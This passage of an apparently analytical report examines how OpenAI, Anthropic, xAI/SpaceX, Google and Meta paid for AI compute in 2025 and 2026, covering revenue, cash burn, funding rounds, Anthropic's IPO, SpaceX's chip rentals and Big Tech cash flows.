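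Most of OpenAI's revenue comes from customers other than its funders. SoftBank paid it $867 million in 2025 and Microsoft paid it $303 million, together 9% of its revenue. Customers also paid more than it cost to serve them. The Decoder reports an adjusted gross margin of 33% for 2025, meaning that about two-thirds of revenue went on running the models and other direct costs. The margin fell from 40% in 2024, partly because OpenAI had to buy expensive capacity at short notice when demand exceeded its forecasts.

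So the claim that suppliers have created OpenAI's demand is hard to support. The critics have a stronger case when they question how much demand there will be. OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, far more than the margin on its sales could cover, and its suppliers' investments will pay off only if revenue from future customers covers that spending too.

### How the compute plans grew

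OpenAI's compute plans have appeared in several versions, which cover different periods and types of spending:

| Date | Amount ($ billion) | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 1,150 | 2025 to 2035 | Tunguz's total for seven suppliers |
| February 2026 | About 600 | Through 2030 | Compute target given to investors |
| February 2026 | 665 | Through 2030 | Training and running AI, in internal forecasts |
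| July 2026 | 856 | 2026 to 2030 | Computing power and infrastructure |

Much of the drop from over $1 trillion to $600 billion may come from the shorter period rather than from a cut in spending. Tunguz's total also relies on estimates, and it counts the $100 billion that Nvidia was going to invest in OpenAI as spending by OpenAI.

The February and July plans are easier to compare. Reuters' *OpenAI Plans $600 Billion Spend on Compute through 2030* (2026) gives no starting year, but both plans end in 2030. If the February target included 2025, that would add only about $16 billion, so the periods match closely enough. The two figures may cover different categories of spending, however. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that the July figure includes infrastructure, which OpenAI may have left out in February. The July figure of $856 billion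 is 43% higher than the $600 billion target but only 29% higher than the $665 billion forecast. OpenAI's plans probably grew, but it is hard to tell by how much.

In the July presentation, prepared for a computing deal, OpenAI also forecast negative free cash flow of $278 billion for the same five years. If all of this shortfall went on compute, outside capital and existing cash would pay for about a third of the $856 billion, and customers would pay for the rest. OpenAI's plan therefore assumes that customers will cover most of its compute before long, with revenue reaching $350 billion in 2030, ten times the 2026 figure.

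OpenAI's free cash flow also leaves out the up-front cost of the data centers it rents. Under its contract with Oracle, OpenAI is to pay $300 billion, at about $60 billion a year. Renting is especially important to OpenAI because it has no credit rating from the major agencies, which makes borrowing in its own name expensive.

### The rising cash burn

In early 2025 OpenAI expected to generate more cash than it would use between 2026 and 2030, but its forecasts then worsened quickly. The five-year totals in the table's first three rows are sums of yearly figures from The Decoder.

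| Forecast made | Cash burn in 2026 ($ billion) | Cash burn in 2027 ($ billion) | Total for 2026 to 2030 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 8 | 20 | Surplus of 14 |
| Autumn 2025 | 17 | 35 | 69 |
| February 2026 | 25 | 57 | 179 |
| May 2026 | – | – | About 305 |
| July 2026 | – | – | 278 |
| December 2026 | 45 | 40 | – |

Stan presents the July forecast as an improvement. It was better than May's but still about $100 billion worse than February's. Some accounts of the February forecasts confuse spending with cash burn. Rolfes describes the $665 billion as cumulative cash burn, whereas The Information, which obtained the forecasts, describes it as the cost of running and training AI.

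The latest figures, in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), put OpenAI's expected cash burn for 2026 at $45 billion. The company burned $2.5 billion in the first half of 2025, according to *OpenAI's First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg, 2025). It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, so it would have to burn about $41 billion in the remaining nine months to reach the forecast. 杨 attributes the increase mainly to large compute contracts and hardware development, including a custom AI chip and a consumer device.

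The combined forecast for the two years has hardly changed, from $82 billion in February to $85 billion in December. OpenAI is spending more of the money earlier and expects higher revenue to make up for it in 2027. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company forecasts revenue of about $105 billion for that year, up from the $62 billion it expected in February.

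### What paid for compute in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's revenue plus its cash burn equals the total cash it used, and any new capital beyond the burn went into its reserves.

| $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | Basis for 2025 | Basis for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute bill | 16 | 50 | Epoch AI's estimate | Brockman's forecast in May |
| Other cash costs | 5 | 30 | Estimate, by subtraction | Estimate, by subtraction |
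| Customer revenue | 13 | 35 | Audited accounts | Company forecast |
| Cash burn | 8 | 45 | Press reports | Company forecast |
| New outside capital | 40 | 87 | Announced amount of SoftBank's round | Estimate from the March round |
| Added to reserves | 32 | 42 | Estimate, by subtraction | Estimate, by subtraction |

On these figures, outside capital paid for $8 billion of OpenAI's $16 billion compute bill in 2025. The true share was probably higher than half, because the figures leave only $5 billion for other costs, and sales and marketing expenses alone were $5.7 billion. OpenAI must have paid for some of its compute without using cash. It owed Microsoft $3.6 billion at the end of the year, and the blog Virtual Uncle, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the $8 billion figure excludes computing credits from Microsoft. Those credits are also outside capital, although OpenAI didn't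 receive them as cash.

The method used above for Anthropic gives a higher outside share of compute funding for OpenAI. OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, of which about $18 billion was for things other than compute. That $18 billion exceeds its revenue, so by this method outsiders paid for all of its compute. But the $18 billion includes pay in stock, which uses no cash, so the true outside share was somewhere between half and all.

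The compute bill is the least certain figure for 2026. In February, OpenAI's forecasts implied total cash spending of $55 billion. By December the total had risen to $80 billion. Brockman gave his $50 billion estimate of the compute bill between those dates. If the whole $25 billion increase went on compute and came after his testimony, the bill would be $75 billion. Outside capital would then cover about 60% of it, compared with 90% if the bill stayed at $50 billion. In either case, investors paid for most of OpenAI's compute in the year it became a follower, while Anthropic's customers paid for all of its compute in the first half of that year.

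OpenAI should have about $82 billion left at the end of 2026, enough for two years at the burn rate it forecasts for 2027. That forecast depends heavily on revenue. If revenue grows by 30% every quarter, the rate OpenAI expects for the last quarter of 2026, it will reach $105 billion in 2027. If it reaches only the $62 billion that OpenAI predicted in February, and spending stays as planned, the company will burn $83 billion and use up its reserves within the year. It would then have to cut its research compute or find new investors. It could count on Amazon's $35 billion only if it had listed its shares or reached the milestone by then.

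## Anthropic's share sale and OpenAI's funding round in late 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both sought money from investors in the autumn of 2026, while AI shares were falling. Anthropic, which by then had more revenue than OpenAI, raised almost $118 billion. OpenAI sought $30 billion and had raised about $11 billion by early December.

### From October to early December

OpenAI began its funding round in September with a target of $30 billion, and it wanted investors to value the company at $1.4 trillion or more, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). On October 8, AI shares fell on a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people had believed. The reported figure was $50 billion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher,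 2026).

By October 25 OpenAI had lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion. Investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue were leading the round, which people close to it called an "opportunistic" bridge to a stock market listing, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). OpenAI gave investors until October 30 to commit. AI shares dropped sharply that day, some investors reduced their amounts, and OpenAI cut its target to $20 billion, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (HedgeCo.Net, 2026).

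OpenAI's investors wired $11 billion on November 6, and the company was still looking for up to $9 billion more, according to Deutscher.

On November 17, Anthropic proposed to sell 825 million shares in its initial public offering at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of that range. It then increased the offering to 980 million shares at $83 each. Trading began on November 19, and the shares closed 17% above the offer price while the Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that US share indexes hit seven-month lows that day.

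On December 1 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had given investors more time. One financial adviser said that none of their firm's wealthy clients had shown any interest, and that existing investors had needed "lots of arm twisting".

### How much Anthropic raised

Reports of the sale range from $81 billion to almost $120 billion because they count different parts of it. Anthropic (2026) gave the full breakdown when the sale closed on November 20:

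| Part of the sale | Shares (million) | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Base offering | 980 | 81.3 |
| Extra shares the underwriters could choose to buy | 147 | 12.2 |
| Private sale to seven suppliers | 313 | 26.0 |
| Total | 1,440 | 119.5 |

Existing shareholders sold about $2 billion of this, so Anthropic itself received $117.6 billion before fees.

The seven suppliers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. They bought non-voting shares at the public price and provided 22% of the money Anthropic raised, which was more than twice what OpenAI had raised from all its investors by November 6. Nvidia and Microsoft had also invested in OpenAI in March, so not all the suppliers were choosing one developer over the other.

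### Why the valuations conflict

Anthropic had about 13.2 billion shares after the sale, or about 18 billion counting those it would have to issue if holders of convertible notes, staff options and similar rights claimed their shares. To value the company, some reports multiply the share price by the smaller count. Others use the larger count, which gives the fully diluted value. The values below are calculated from these two counts.

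| Date | Share price ($) | Value of existing shares ($ trillion) | Fully diluted value ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | 83.00 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| November 19, open | 111.50 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| November 19, close | 97.17 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| November 24, close | 81.91 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| November 30, close | 106.45 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| December 3, close | About 121 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| December 4, 9:47 a.m. | 114.44 | 1.5 | 2.1 |

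*Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) gives the November 24 price, and *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (AiSeek, 2026) gives the November 30 price. The December 4 price comes from *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (每日经济新闻, 2026). It was 5.45% below the previous close, and the December 3 price is calculated from that.

Dina, citing the *Financial Times*, reported on December 2 that Anthropic had listed at $1.5 trillion and was trading at $1.4 trillion. The $1.5 trillion is a fully diluted value and the $1.4 trillion apparently is not, which would explain why it is lower even though the shares had risen 28% by November 30. Valuations in private funding rounds are usually fully diluted, so OpenAI's $1.25 trillion is best compared with the fully diluted values in the last column.

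### Third-quarter results

Investors could compare the two businesses more closely than before, because Anthropic had to publish its accounts and reporters obtained OpenAI's main figures.

| $ billion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Third-quarter revenue | 17.0 | About 10 |
| Operating costs | 17.5 | About 23.5 |
| Operating loss | 0.6 | About 13.5 |
| Annualized revenue, end of September | 71 | 50 |
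| Latest annualized revenue | 81 (end of October) | 50 (end of November) |

OpenAI's costs are its revenue plus its operating loss. The annualized figures come from *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Anthropic's revenue is the final figure of $16.956 billion from its amended prospectus, slightly above the $16.8 billion in early reports.

OpenAI spent about a third more than Anthropic during the quarter and lost $1.35 for every dollar of revenue, while Anthropic lost about three cents. Anthropic had made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and it blamed the change mainly on $5 billion of compute rented at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).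 Without that charge and stock-based pay, Anthropic's operating margin was 15%, down from 19% (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.7 times OpenAI's partly because the two companies account differently for sales through cloud companies. If such sales made up 44% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter, as they did over the first nine months of the year, they came to $7.5 billion. In 2025 Anthropic kept roughly 36 cents of each dollar of these sales after compute costs and the cloud company's cut. If that still held, OpenAI's method would reduce the $7.5 billion to $2.7 billion and Anthropic's total revenue to about $12.2 billion, or 1.2 times OpenAI's.

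The gap in losses would stay the same, because the method removes equal amounts of revenue and cost. The large difference in losses is therefore much more certain than the difference in revenue.

### Borrowing without a credit rating

A developer that cannot sell enough shares may try to borrow instead. Borrowing is harder for OpenAI because it still has no credit rating, a published judgment of how likely a borrower is to repay. Many insurers and bond funds limit how much unrated debt they hold, so OpenAI has fewer possible lenders.

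OpenAI has relied on the credit of financially stronger companies. Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data center project in Ohio that OpenAI is renting, and Oracle has borrowed heavily to build what it promised OpenAI under their $300 billion contract. Doubts about both companies' credit grew in the same weeks as OpenAI's funding round. On November 25 the rating agency S&P warned that it might downgrade Nvidia. On December 4 Reuters reported that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default had reached a record, as investors worried more about OpenAI's finances. Oracle had earlier said it had all the funding it needed for the contract.

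This kind of support can weaken just when a developer needs it most. Doubts about OpenAI raise Oracle's borrowing costs, which could make Oracle less willing to build for OpenAI.

Anthropic also depends on guarantees from Broadcom and Google, but it has far more cash. It had $146.6 billion at the end of September, including an unused credit line, and the share sale raised this to about $264 billion before fees and later spending. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments falls due within 12 months.

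### Did investors choose the leader?

One explanation for the difference is that investors preferred the developer with higher revenue and smaller losses. An investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* that the two valuations "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". At Anthropic's offer price, OpenAI's valuation was about 17% lower than Anthropic's.

The order of events supports this explanation. OpenAI lowered its valuation after the October report about its revenue, and it had more trouble raising money as its sales stalled. It had expected annualized revenue of at least $70 billion by the end of the year, but that revenue hardly moved between September and November. By then it was 20% below OpenAI's plan, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

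The Information's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation* reports that sales growth also slowed at Anthropic, the leader, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and that some investors left an October meeting expecting the company to limit its valuation target. Anthropic eventually listed at $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion people had first expected.

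The alternative explanation is that OpenAI asked too much for its shares. Its $1.25 trillion valuation was 25 times its annualized revenue, while Anthropic's offer price valued it at about 19 times. But adjusting Anthropic's revenue to OpenAI's accounting method, as above, raises its multiple to about 26. OpenAI was therefore asking for about the same multiple as a company that lost far less money and was still growing.

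The two sales also reached different buyers. Anyone with a brokerage account could buy Anthropic's shares and sell them the next day. Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offering for individual investors, which would be $16 billion of the base offering alone. OpenAI's new investors may not be able to sell their shares easily until the company lists. They also had no public prospectus, and Myers and Majluf argued that buyers who know less than the managers tend to demand a discount. Many of OpenAI's usual backers had already put money into its very large March round.

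Weak demand for GPT-6.2 may also explain why OpenAI found the remaining $9 billion so hard to raise. It cannot explain the first cuts, because OpenAI released the model on November 17, after it had reduced both the valuation and the target and collected the $11 billion. The previous model, GPT-6, had sold well in September. In the week to December 3, GPT-6.2 had 5.9% of estimated spending on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. OpenRouter covers only a small part of OpenAI's business, but people familiar with the company also blamed GPT-6.2 for OpenAI's flat revenue.

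Both companies faced the falling market, so it cannot explain much of the difference. Anthropic's shares fell as low as $73.85 in the week after the listing. Even at that price, the new shares it sold would have raised about $105 billion if buyers had wanted as many.

The autumn figures exaggerate investors' preference, because OpenAI had done most of its fundraising earlier in the year. Anthropic raised about $213 billion in three large share sales in 2026, while OpenAI raised roughly $98 billion. That is a ratio of 2.2, compared with nearly 11 in the autumn. It is still larger than the ratio of their revenues, which was about 1.5 for the first nine months of the year. In terms of the two-developer calculation, outside capital widened the leader's advantage in 2026, although Anthropic has not yet spent most of the money it raised on compute.

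Anthropic had higher revenue than OpenAI, but it also had smaller losses, a public sale and more popular new models, so comparing the two companies over one autumn cannot isolate the effect of revenue. OpenAI still raised $11 billion after losing the revenue lead, at a valuation 47% higher than in March.

OpenAI's listing, planned for the first half of 2027, should provide better evidence. It would be a public sale with published accounts, and OpenAI may still be behind when it happens. If it raised a very large sum at a lower valuation, that would suggest price and the type of sale were the main obstacles in 2026. If investors still held back, its losses and slower sales would be the more likely cause. Two investors told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless market sentiment improved quickly. Even a listing at a low valuation could help it pay for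 compute, since Amazon's remaining $35 billion becomes available if OpenAI goes public.

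## xAI and SpaceX: compute built ahead of revenue

xAI, which makes the Grok models, raised more than $40 billion before it had much income from AI. Elon Musk founded the company in 2023, combined it with the social network X in March 2025 and merged it into SpaceX, which Musk also runs, in February 2026. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, xAI has never been close to leading in revenue, so nearly all the money for its compute had to come from investors and lenders.

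### Funding before the merger

The figures in this table come from company announcements and press reports of the time.

| Date | Outside capital | Valuation ($ billion) | Revenue and cash burn |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | $6 billion of shares | 24 | Almost no revenue |
| December 2024 | $6 billion of shares | About 50 | Run rate about $0.1 billion |
| July 2025 | $5 billion of shares and $5 billion of debt | – | Burning about $1 billion a month |
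| January 2026 | $20 billion of shares | About 230 | Revenue of $107 million in the third quarter of 2025; $7.8 billion burned in the first nine months |

The January 2026 round was about 47 times xAI's annualized revenue, while Anthropic's large rounds from September 2025 onward were less than three times Anthropic's. Investors clearly did not put in this much because of xAI's sales. Some were betting on Musk, and his other companies SpaceX and Tesla invested $2 billion each. Nvidia and Gulf sovereign funds also took part.

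Lenders were harder to convince and charged xAI about 12.5% interest on most of its July 2025 debt, compared with 8.5% on the part of Anthropic's chip financing that had no guarantee. The difference came to about $40 million a year for each billion dollars xAI borrowed at the higher rate.

### A chip lease with no guarantor

xAI also leased chips through an SPV, Valor Compute Infrastructure, in a deal that the investment firm Apollo announced in January 2026. The rent repays the lenders, as in Anthropic's lease, but the lenders have a different kind of protection:

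1. Investors, including Nvidia, put about $1.9 billion of their own money into the SPV.
2. Funds managed by Apollo lead a group that lends it another $3.5 billion, with the chips as collateral.
3. The SPV buys $5.4 billion of equipment and leases it to xAI, which also pays for maintenance, insurance and taxes.
4. No stronger company is known to have promised to cover a shortfall if xAI stops paying.

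If xAI defaulted before the SPV had repaid any of the loan, the losses would depend on the chips' resale price. At $4 billion, the lenders would be repaid in full and the investors would lose $1.4 billion. At $2 billion, the investors would lose everything and the lenders would lose $1.5 billion. Without a guarantor like Broadcom, xAI's SPV had to find investors for about a third of the cost. A weak follower could therefore borrow against chips only after investors had agreed to take the first loss.

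### The merger and the share sale

SpaceX paid for xAI entirely in its own shares. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the combined company's value at $1.25 trillion, including about $250 billion for xAI. SpaceX's *S-1* (2026) attributes the merger to a plan to use the company's satellite factories and rockets to build and launch satellites that carry AI chips.

The merger brought in no new cash, but it gave xAI access to SpaceX's cash reserves and to the income from Starlink, its satellite internet service. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that SpaceX's cash fell from $24.75 billion at the end of 2025 to $15.85 billion three months later, when it had $29.1 billion of debt. That $15.85 billion was less than SpaceX's capital expenditure in the following quarter.

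SpaceX then offered the public about 556 million new shares at $135 each, or $75 billion, according to its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The underwriters bought extra shares, which brought the amount raised to $86.2 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. That was about twice what xAI had raised in its four earlier rounds, though buyers were also paying for a share of Starlink and the rocket business.

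Musk kept about 82% of the votes, so SpaceX's new shareholders cannot force the company to stop spending on AI. They can only sell their shares, which would lower the price and make it more expensive for SpaceX to raise money by issuing new ones. By early August the shares had fallen roughly 50% from their peak of $211, to well below the offer price. Fortune (2026) observed that investors had shown little patience for higher spending without much faster revenue growth.

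### The AI division's accounts

SpaceX reports xAI and X together as one division, which makes Grok look more successful than it was. In the third quarter of 2025 the division had revenue of $813 million, of which xAI itself earned $107 million, or about an eighth.

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 2.6 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
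| Operating loss | 1.6 | 6.4 | 2.5 | 1.3 | – |
| Capital expenditure | – | 12.7 | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |

The annual figures come from *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026), and the first-quarter figures come from Morningstar and Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) gives the second-quarter revenue and loss, and Fortune gives the capital expenditure. The third-quarter figures come from EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

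In the second quarter, the AI division earned $1.15 billion before depreciation and some other costs, which would have paid for about 7% of its capital expenditure. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet division, could not make up the difference. In the third quarter, its operating profit was $2.37 billion, a seventh of what the AI division spent on equipment and buildings. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) puts SpaceX's total operating profit at $2.79 billion, so the AI and rocket divisions together earned about $0.4 billion.

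SpaceX therefore funds its AI division mostly with money from shareholders and lenders, not profits from an older business. It expects total capital expenditure of $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter (Boucher, 2026, *SpaceX Q3 2026*). If the AI division's share stays at 84%, the division will have spent $46 billion to $50 billion in the second half of 2026, more than half of what the share sale raised.

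### What the money bought

Most of xAI's compute is in two data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that they had about 550,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that xAI was using about 615,000 including smaller sites, the least of the five developers it covers. That was about a third of OpenAI's 1.74 million and half of Anthropic's 1.19 million, but xAI's own annualized revenue was less than a tenth of Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

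xAI had used outside capital to acquire a frontier-scale fleet of chips while it had very little AI revenue, and it still lacked enough customers to use all that capacity.

### The rental to Anthropic

In May 2026, as Anthropic was overtaking OpenAI in revenue, it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. The price was $1.25 billion a month, or $15 billion a year, which was about twice what Anthropic had spent on compute in 2025. The two companies have since enlarged the deal:

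| Terms published | Monthly fee at full capacity ($ billion) | Maximum total ($ billion) | First date for giving 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 1.25 | About 45 | After three months |
| September 2026 | – | 84.5 | – |
| October 2026 | About 3.1 | 120.5 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gives the June and October terms. The September total comes from *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (IT之家, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. The June deal covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips, more than 220,000 of them in Colossus 1. Anthropic expects to have all the capacity in the October deal by December 2026.

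The agreements run into 2029, but either side could end one in early April 2027 and the other at the end of May. From December on, less than a sixth of the $120.5 billion is firmly committed, because Anthropic would pay at most about $19 billion through the end of May at $3.1 billion a month.

Anthropic quickly became SpaceX's largest customer. SpaceX's accounts for the third quarter attribute 34.5% of its revenue, or about $5 billion, to an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. That sum equals about two-thirds of the AI division's revenue. It nearly matches the $5 billion of expensive short-term compute that Anthropic blamed for its third-quarter loss, so SpaceX was probably the main seller of that compute.

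### Why rent to a rival?

SpaceX described the rental as a way to earn money from capacity it was not using. It said in its filing, quoted by WIRED, that it also had enough compute for its own models and that its "dual monetization strategy" gave it several ways to earn a return. SpaceX was training its next large model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 at the time, according to the filing as quoted by Willison (2026).

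Technical problems may also have given SpaceX a reason to rent out Colossus 1. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting the site to its other data centers because of mismatched chips and delays in sending data between them. These problems would matter less to a tenant that used the site by itself. If the report is right, xAI had spent some of its money on compute that was worth more to Anthropic than to xAI.

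The rental was still very lucrative. A year's rent at the original price would exceed the AI division's capital expenditure in 2025, and Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may be paying a large premium. Google also rents compute from SpaceX, for $920 million a month, and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Reflection AI, a smaller developer, agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

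This demand supports SpaceX's statement to the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June that it could easily find other customers or use the chips itself if Anthropic left. Musk also said that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the deal's short term. A developer that had given up on competing would have had more reason to ask for a long one.

By November, though, Musk was worried that renting out compute might be more profitable than developing new AI, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. SpaceX was giving up rent on every chip it used for its own research. Musk told engineers that wasting chips was a firing offense and put aside some internal projects, including the image generator Grok Imagine.

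### Who ended up with the compute

The effect on the compute gap could be large. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 1.9 times as much compute as xAI. If xAI had then handed over Colossus 1, which investors' money had paid for and which had roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, Anthropic would have had about 4.7 times as much, assuming nothing else changed.

But Anthropic's rental payments are also customer revenue for SpaceX, which can use them to build more data centers. SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of June and 1.7 gigawatts at the end of September. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) reports that Musk expected 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of the year and about 10 gigawatts more in 2027. Epoch AI reported in May that SpaceX was aiming for about 1.4 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 alone, more than twice what xAI used at the end of 2025.

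The expansion doesn't prove that SpaceX is building mainly for Grok. SpaceX's capacity will roughly double in the second half of 2026, by Musk's forecast, while Anthropic's monthly fee rises 2.5 times. Unless prices have gone up, Anthropic's share of SpaceX's compute is growing. SpaceX may still have more compute left for itself than before because its total capacity is growing so fast, but it hasn't published how it divides that capacity.

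SpaceX also acquired the maker of Cursor, a popular coding tool, for $60 billion in an effort to gain customers and increase its own use of compute. The AI division spent less than that, about $53 billion, on equipment and buildings from the start of 2025 to September 2026, which suggests that paying users had become at least as scarce as chips.

Dean's forecast that xAI would have spent about $100 billion on hardware by 2027 was fairly accurate. At the current rate, the AI division's capital spending since the start of 2025 will reach $82 billion to $86 billion by the end of 2026. But Dean expected xAI to use that hardware itself and gain on OpenAI, and did not anticipate a backer that would build the data centers and rent much of their capacity to the revenue leader.

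Rent won't replace outside capital soon. At full capacity the three rentals would bring in about $12.5 billion a quarter, less than half of the AI division's likely capital expenditure in the last quarter of 2026. Gerut cites analysts who expect SpaceX's debt to reach $350 billion in 2029. This income could also fall sharply. In November, after reports that Anthropic might stop renting in mid-2027, Musk said that SpaceX would happily take the compute back but that the opposite was more likely.

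SpaceX can also end the agreements, and *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that it can give notice before much of Anthropic's long-term capacity arrives. The SpaceX rental will cost about $37 billion a year at full capacity, compared with about $46 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under its longer-term commitments in the year to September 2027. SpaceX could therefore take away a large part of Anthropic's compute at three months' notice, if it were willing to give up the rent.

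## Google and Meta: AI funded by an established business

Google and Meta, unlike SpaceX, each have an older business that earns enough to pay for frontier AI. In the 12 months to September 2026, Google's parent, Alphabet, generated $180 billion of cash from operations, according to OpenCapital, and Meta generated about $133 billion. Anthropic, the revenue leader, had annualized revenue of about $68 billion in the third quarter, before any costs.

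Very little of the two companies' cash comes from selling frontier models. In the third quarter, Meta earned $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion in revenue from advertising, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Alphabet's $127.6 billion in revenue included $63.4 billion from search and $30.7 billion from its cloud business, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The cloud figure includes sales of Google's Gemini models, ordinary computing services, office software and AI chips.

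For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the two companies' AI labs, money from the established business works like outside capital that doesn't depend on how well their models sell. Meta is the clearer case. From the start of 2025 to the end of the third quarter of 2026, it put $158 billion into equipment and buildings, though not all of it was for the lab. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced Muse Wonder, "our first frontier model", in that quarter's results (Meta, 2026).

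The funding depends on the older business, which AI could damage. Google's search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*), and some investors fear that people are asking chatbots instead of searching. A rival with a better chatbot could therefore reduce DeepMind's funding without competing for the same investors.

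### Cash flow from 2024 to September 2026

| $ billion | Alphabet, 2024 | Alphabet, 2025 | Alphabet, first nine months of 2026 | Meta, 2024 | Meta, 2025 | Meta, first nine months of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 125.3 | 164.7 | 127.1 | 91.3 | 115.8 | 96.9 |
| Capital expenditure | 52.5 | 91.4 | 132.0 | 39.2 | 72.2 | 85.8 |
| Free cash flow | 72.8 | 73.3 | −4.8 | 52.1 | 43.6 | 11.1 |
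| New borrowing, minus repayments | About 1 | About 36 | About 80 | 10.4 | 29.9 | At least 24.9 |
| New shares sold | 0 | 0 | 62.0 | 0 | 0 | None known |

Alphabet's 2026 figures come from its half-year accounts and Rijo (2026), *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*. Its 2025 cash flow is calculated from Rijo's and OpenCapital's totals, and its 2024 figures and 2025 borrowing come from annual accounts and press reports of the time. The Meta columns use its annual and half-year results and press reports on the third quarter. Meta's capital expenditure includes some lease payments that Alphabet's excludes.

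Alphabet's profit is a poor guide to what it can spend. It reported net income of $174.8 billion for the first half of 2026, but $135.8 billion of its pre-tax income was gains on securities, which brought in no cash. In the third quarter it recorded an $8.7 billion loss on such holdings. In *알파벳, 2분기 연속 잉여현금흐름 적자...시간외 10%대 급락*, 정 (2026) attributes the loss to Alphabet's stakes in SpaceX and Anthropic.

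### How much compute reaches the labs

Neither company publishes what share of its compute goes to its AI lab. Alphabet's servers also run Search, YouTube and the cloud business, and Meta's also run the systems that select posts and advertisements for users. In January 2026 Meta named both its lab and its core business as reasons for higher capital expenditure, but did not say how much would go to each. The boundary between lab and product compute is also unclear. For example, when Gemini writes an answer above Google's search results, the compute could count as DeepMind's or Search's.

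Epoch AI's chip estimates suggest a minimum cost for the compute used by DeepMind and Meta's lab. At the end of 2025, each used more than xAI, which used about 615,000 H100-equivalents. At OpenAI's ratio of power to computing, that much compute would need about 0.67 gigawatts, which would cost roughly $25 billion to build at typical prices. That is a bit over a fifth of Meta's combined capital expenditure in 2024 and 2025, and about a sixth of Alphabet's. Alphabet's minimum could be half as much, because Google's own chips are cheaper.

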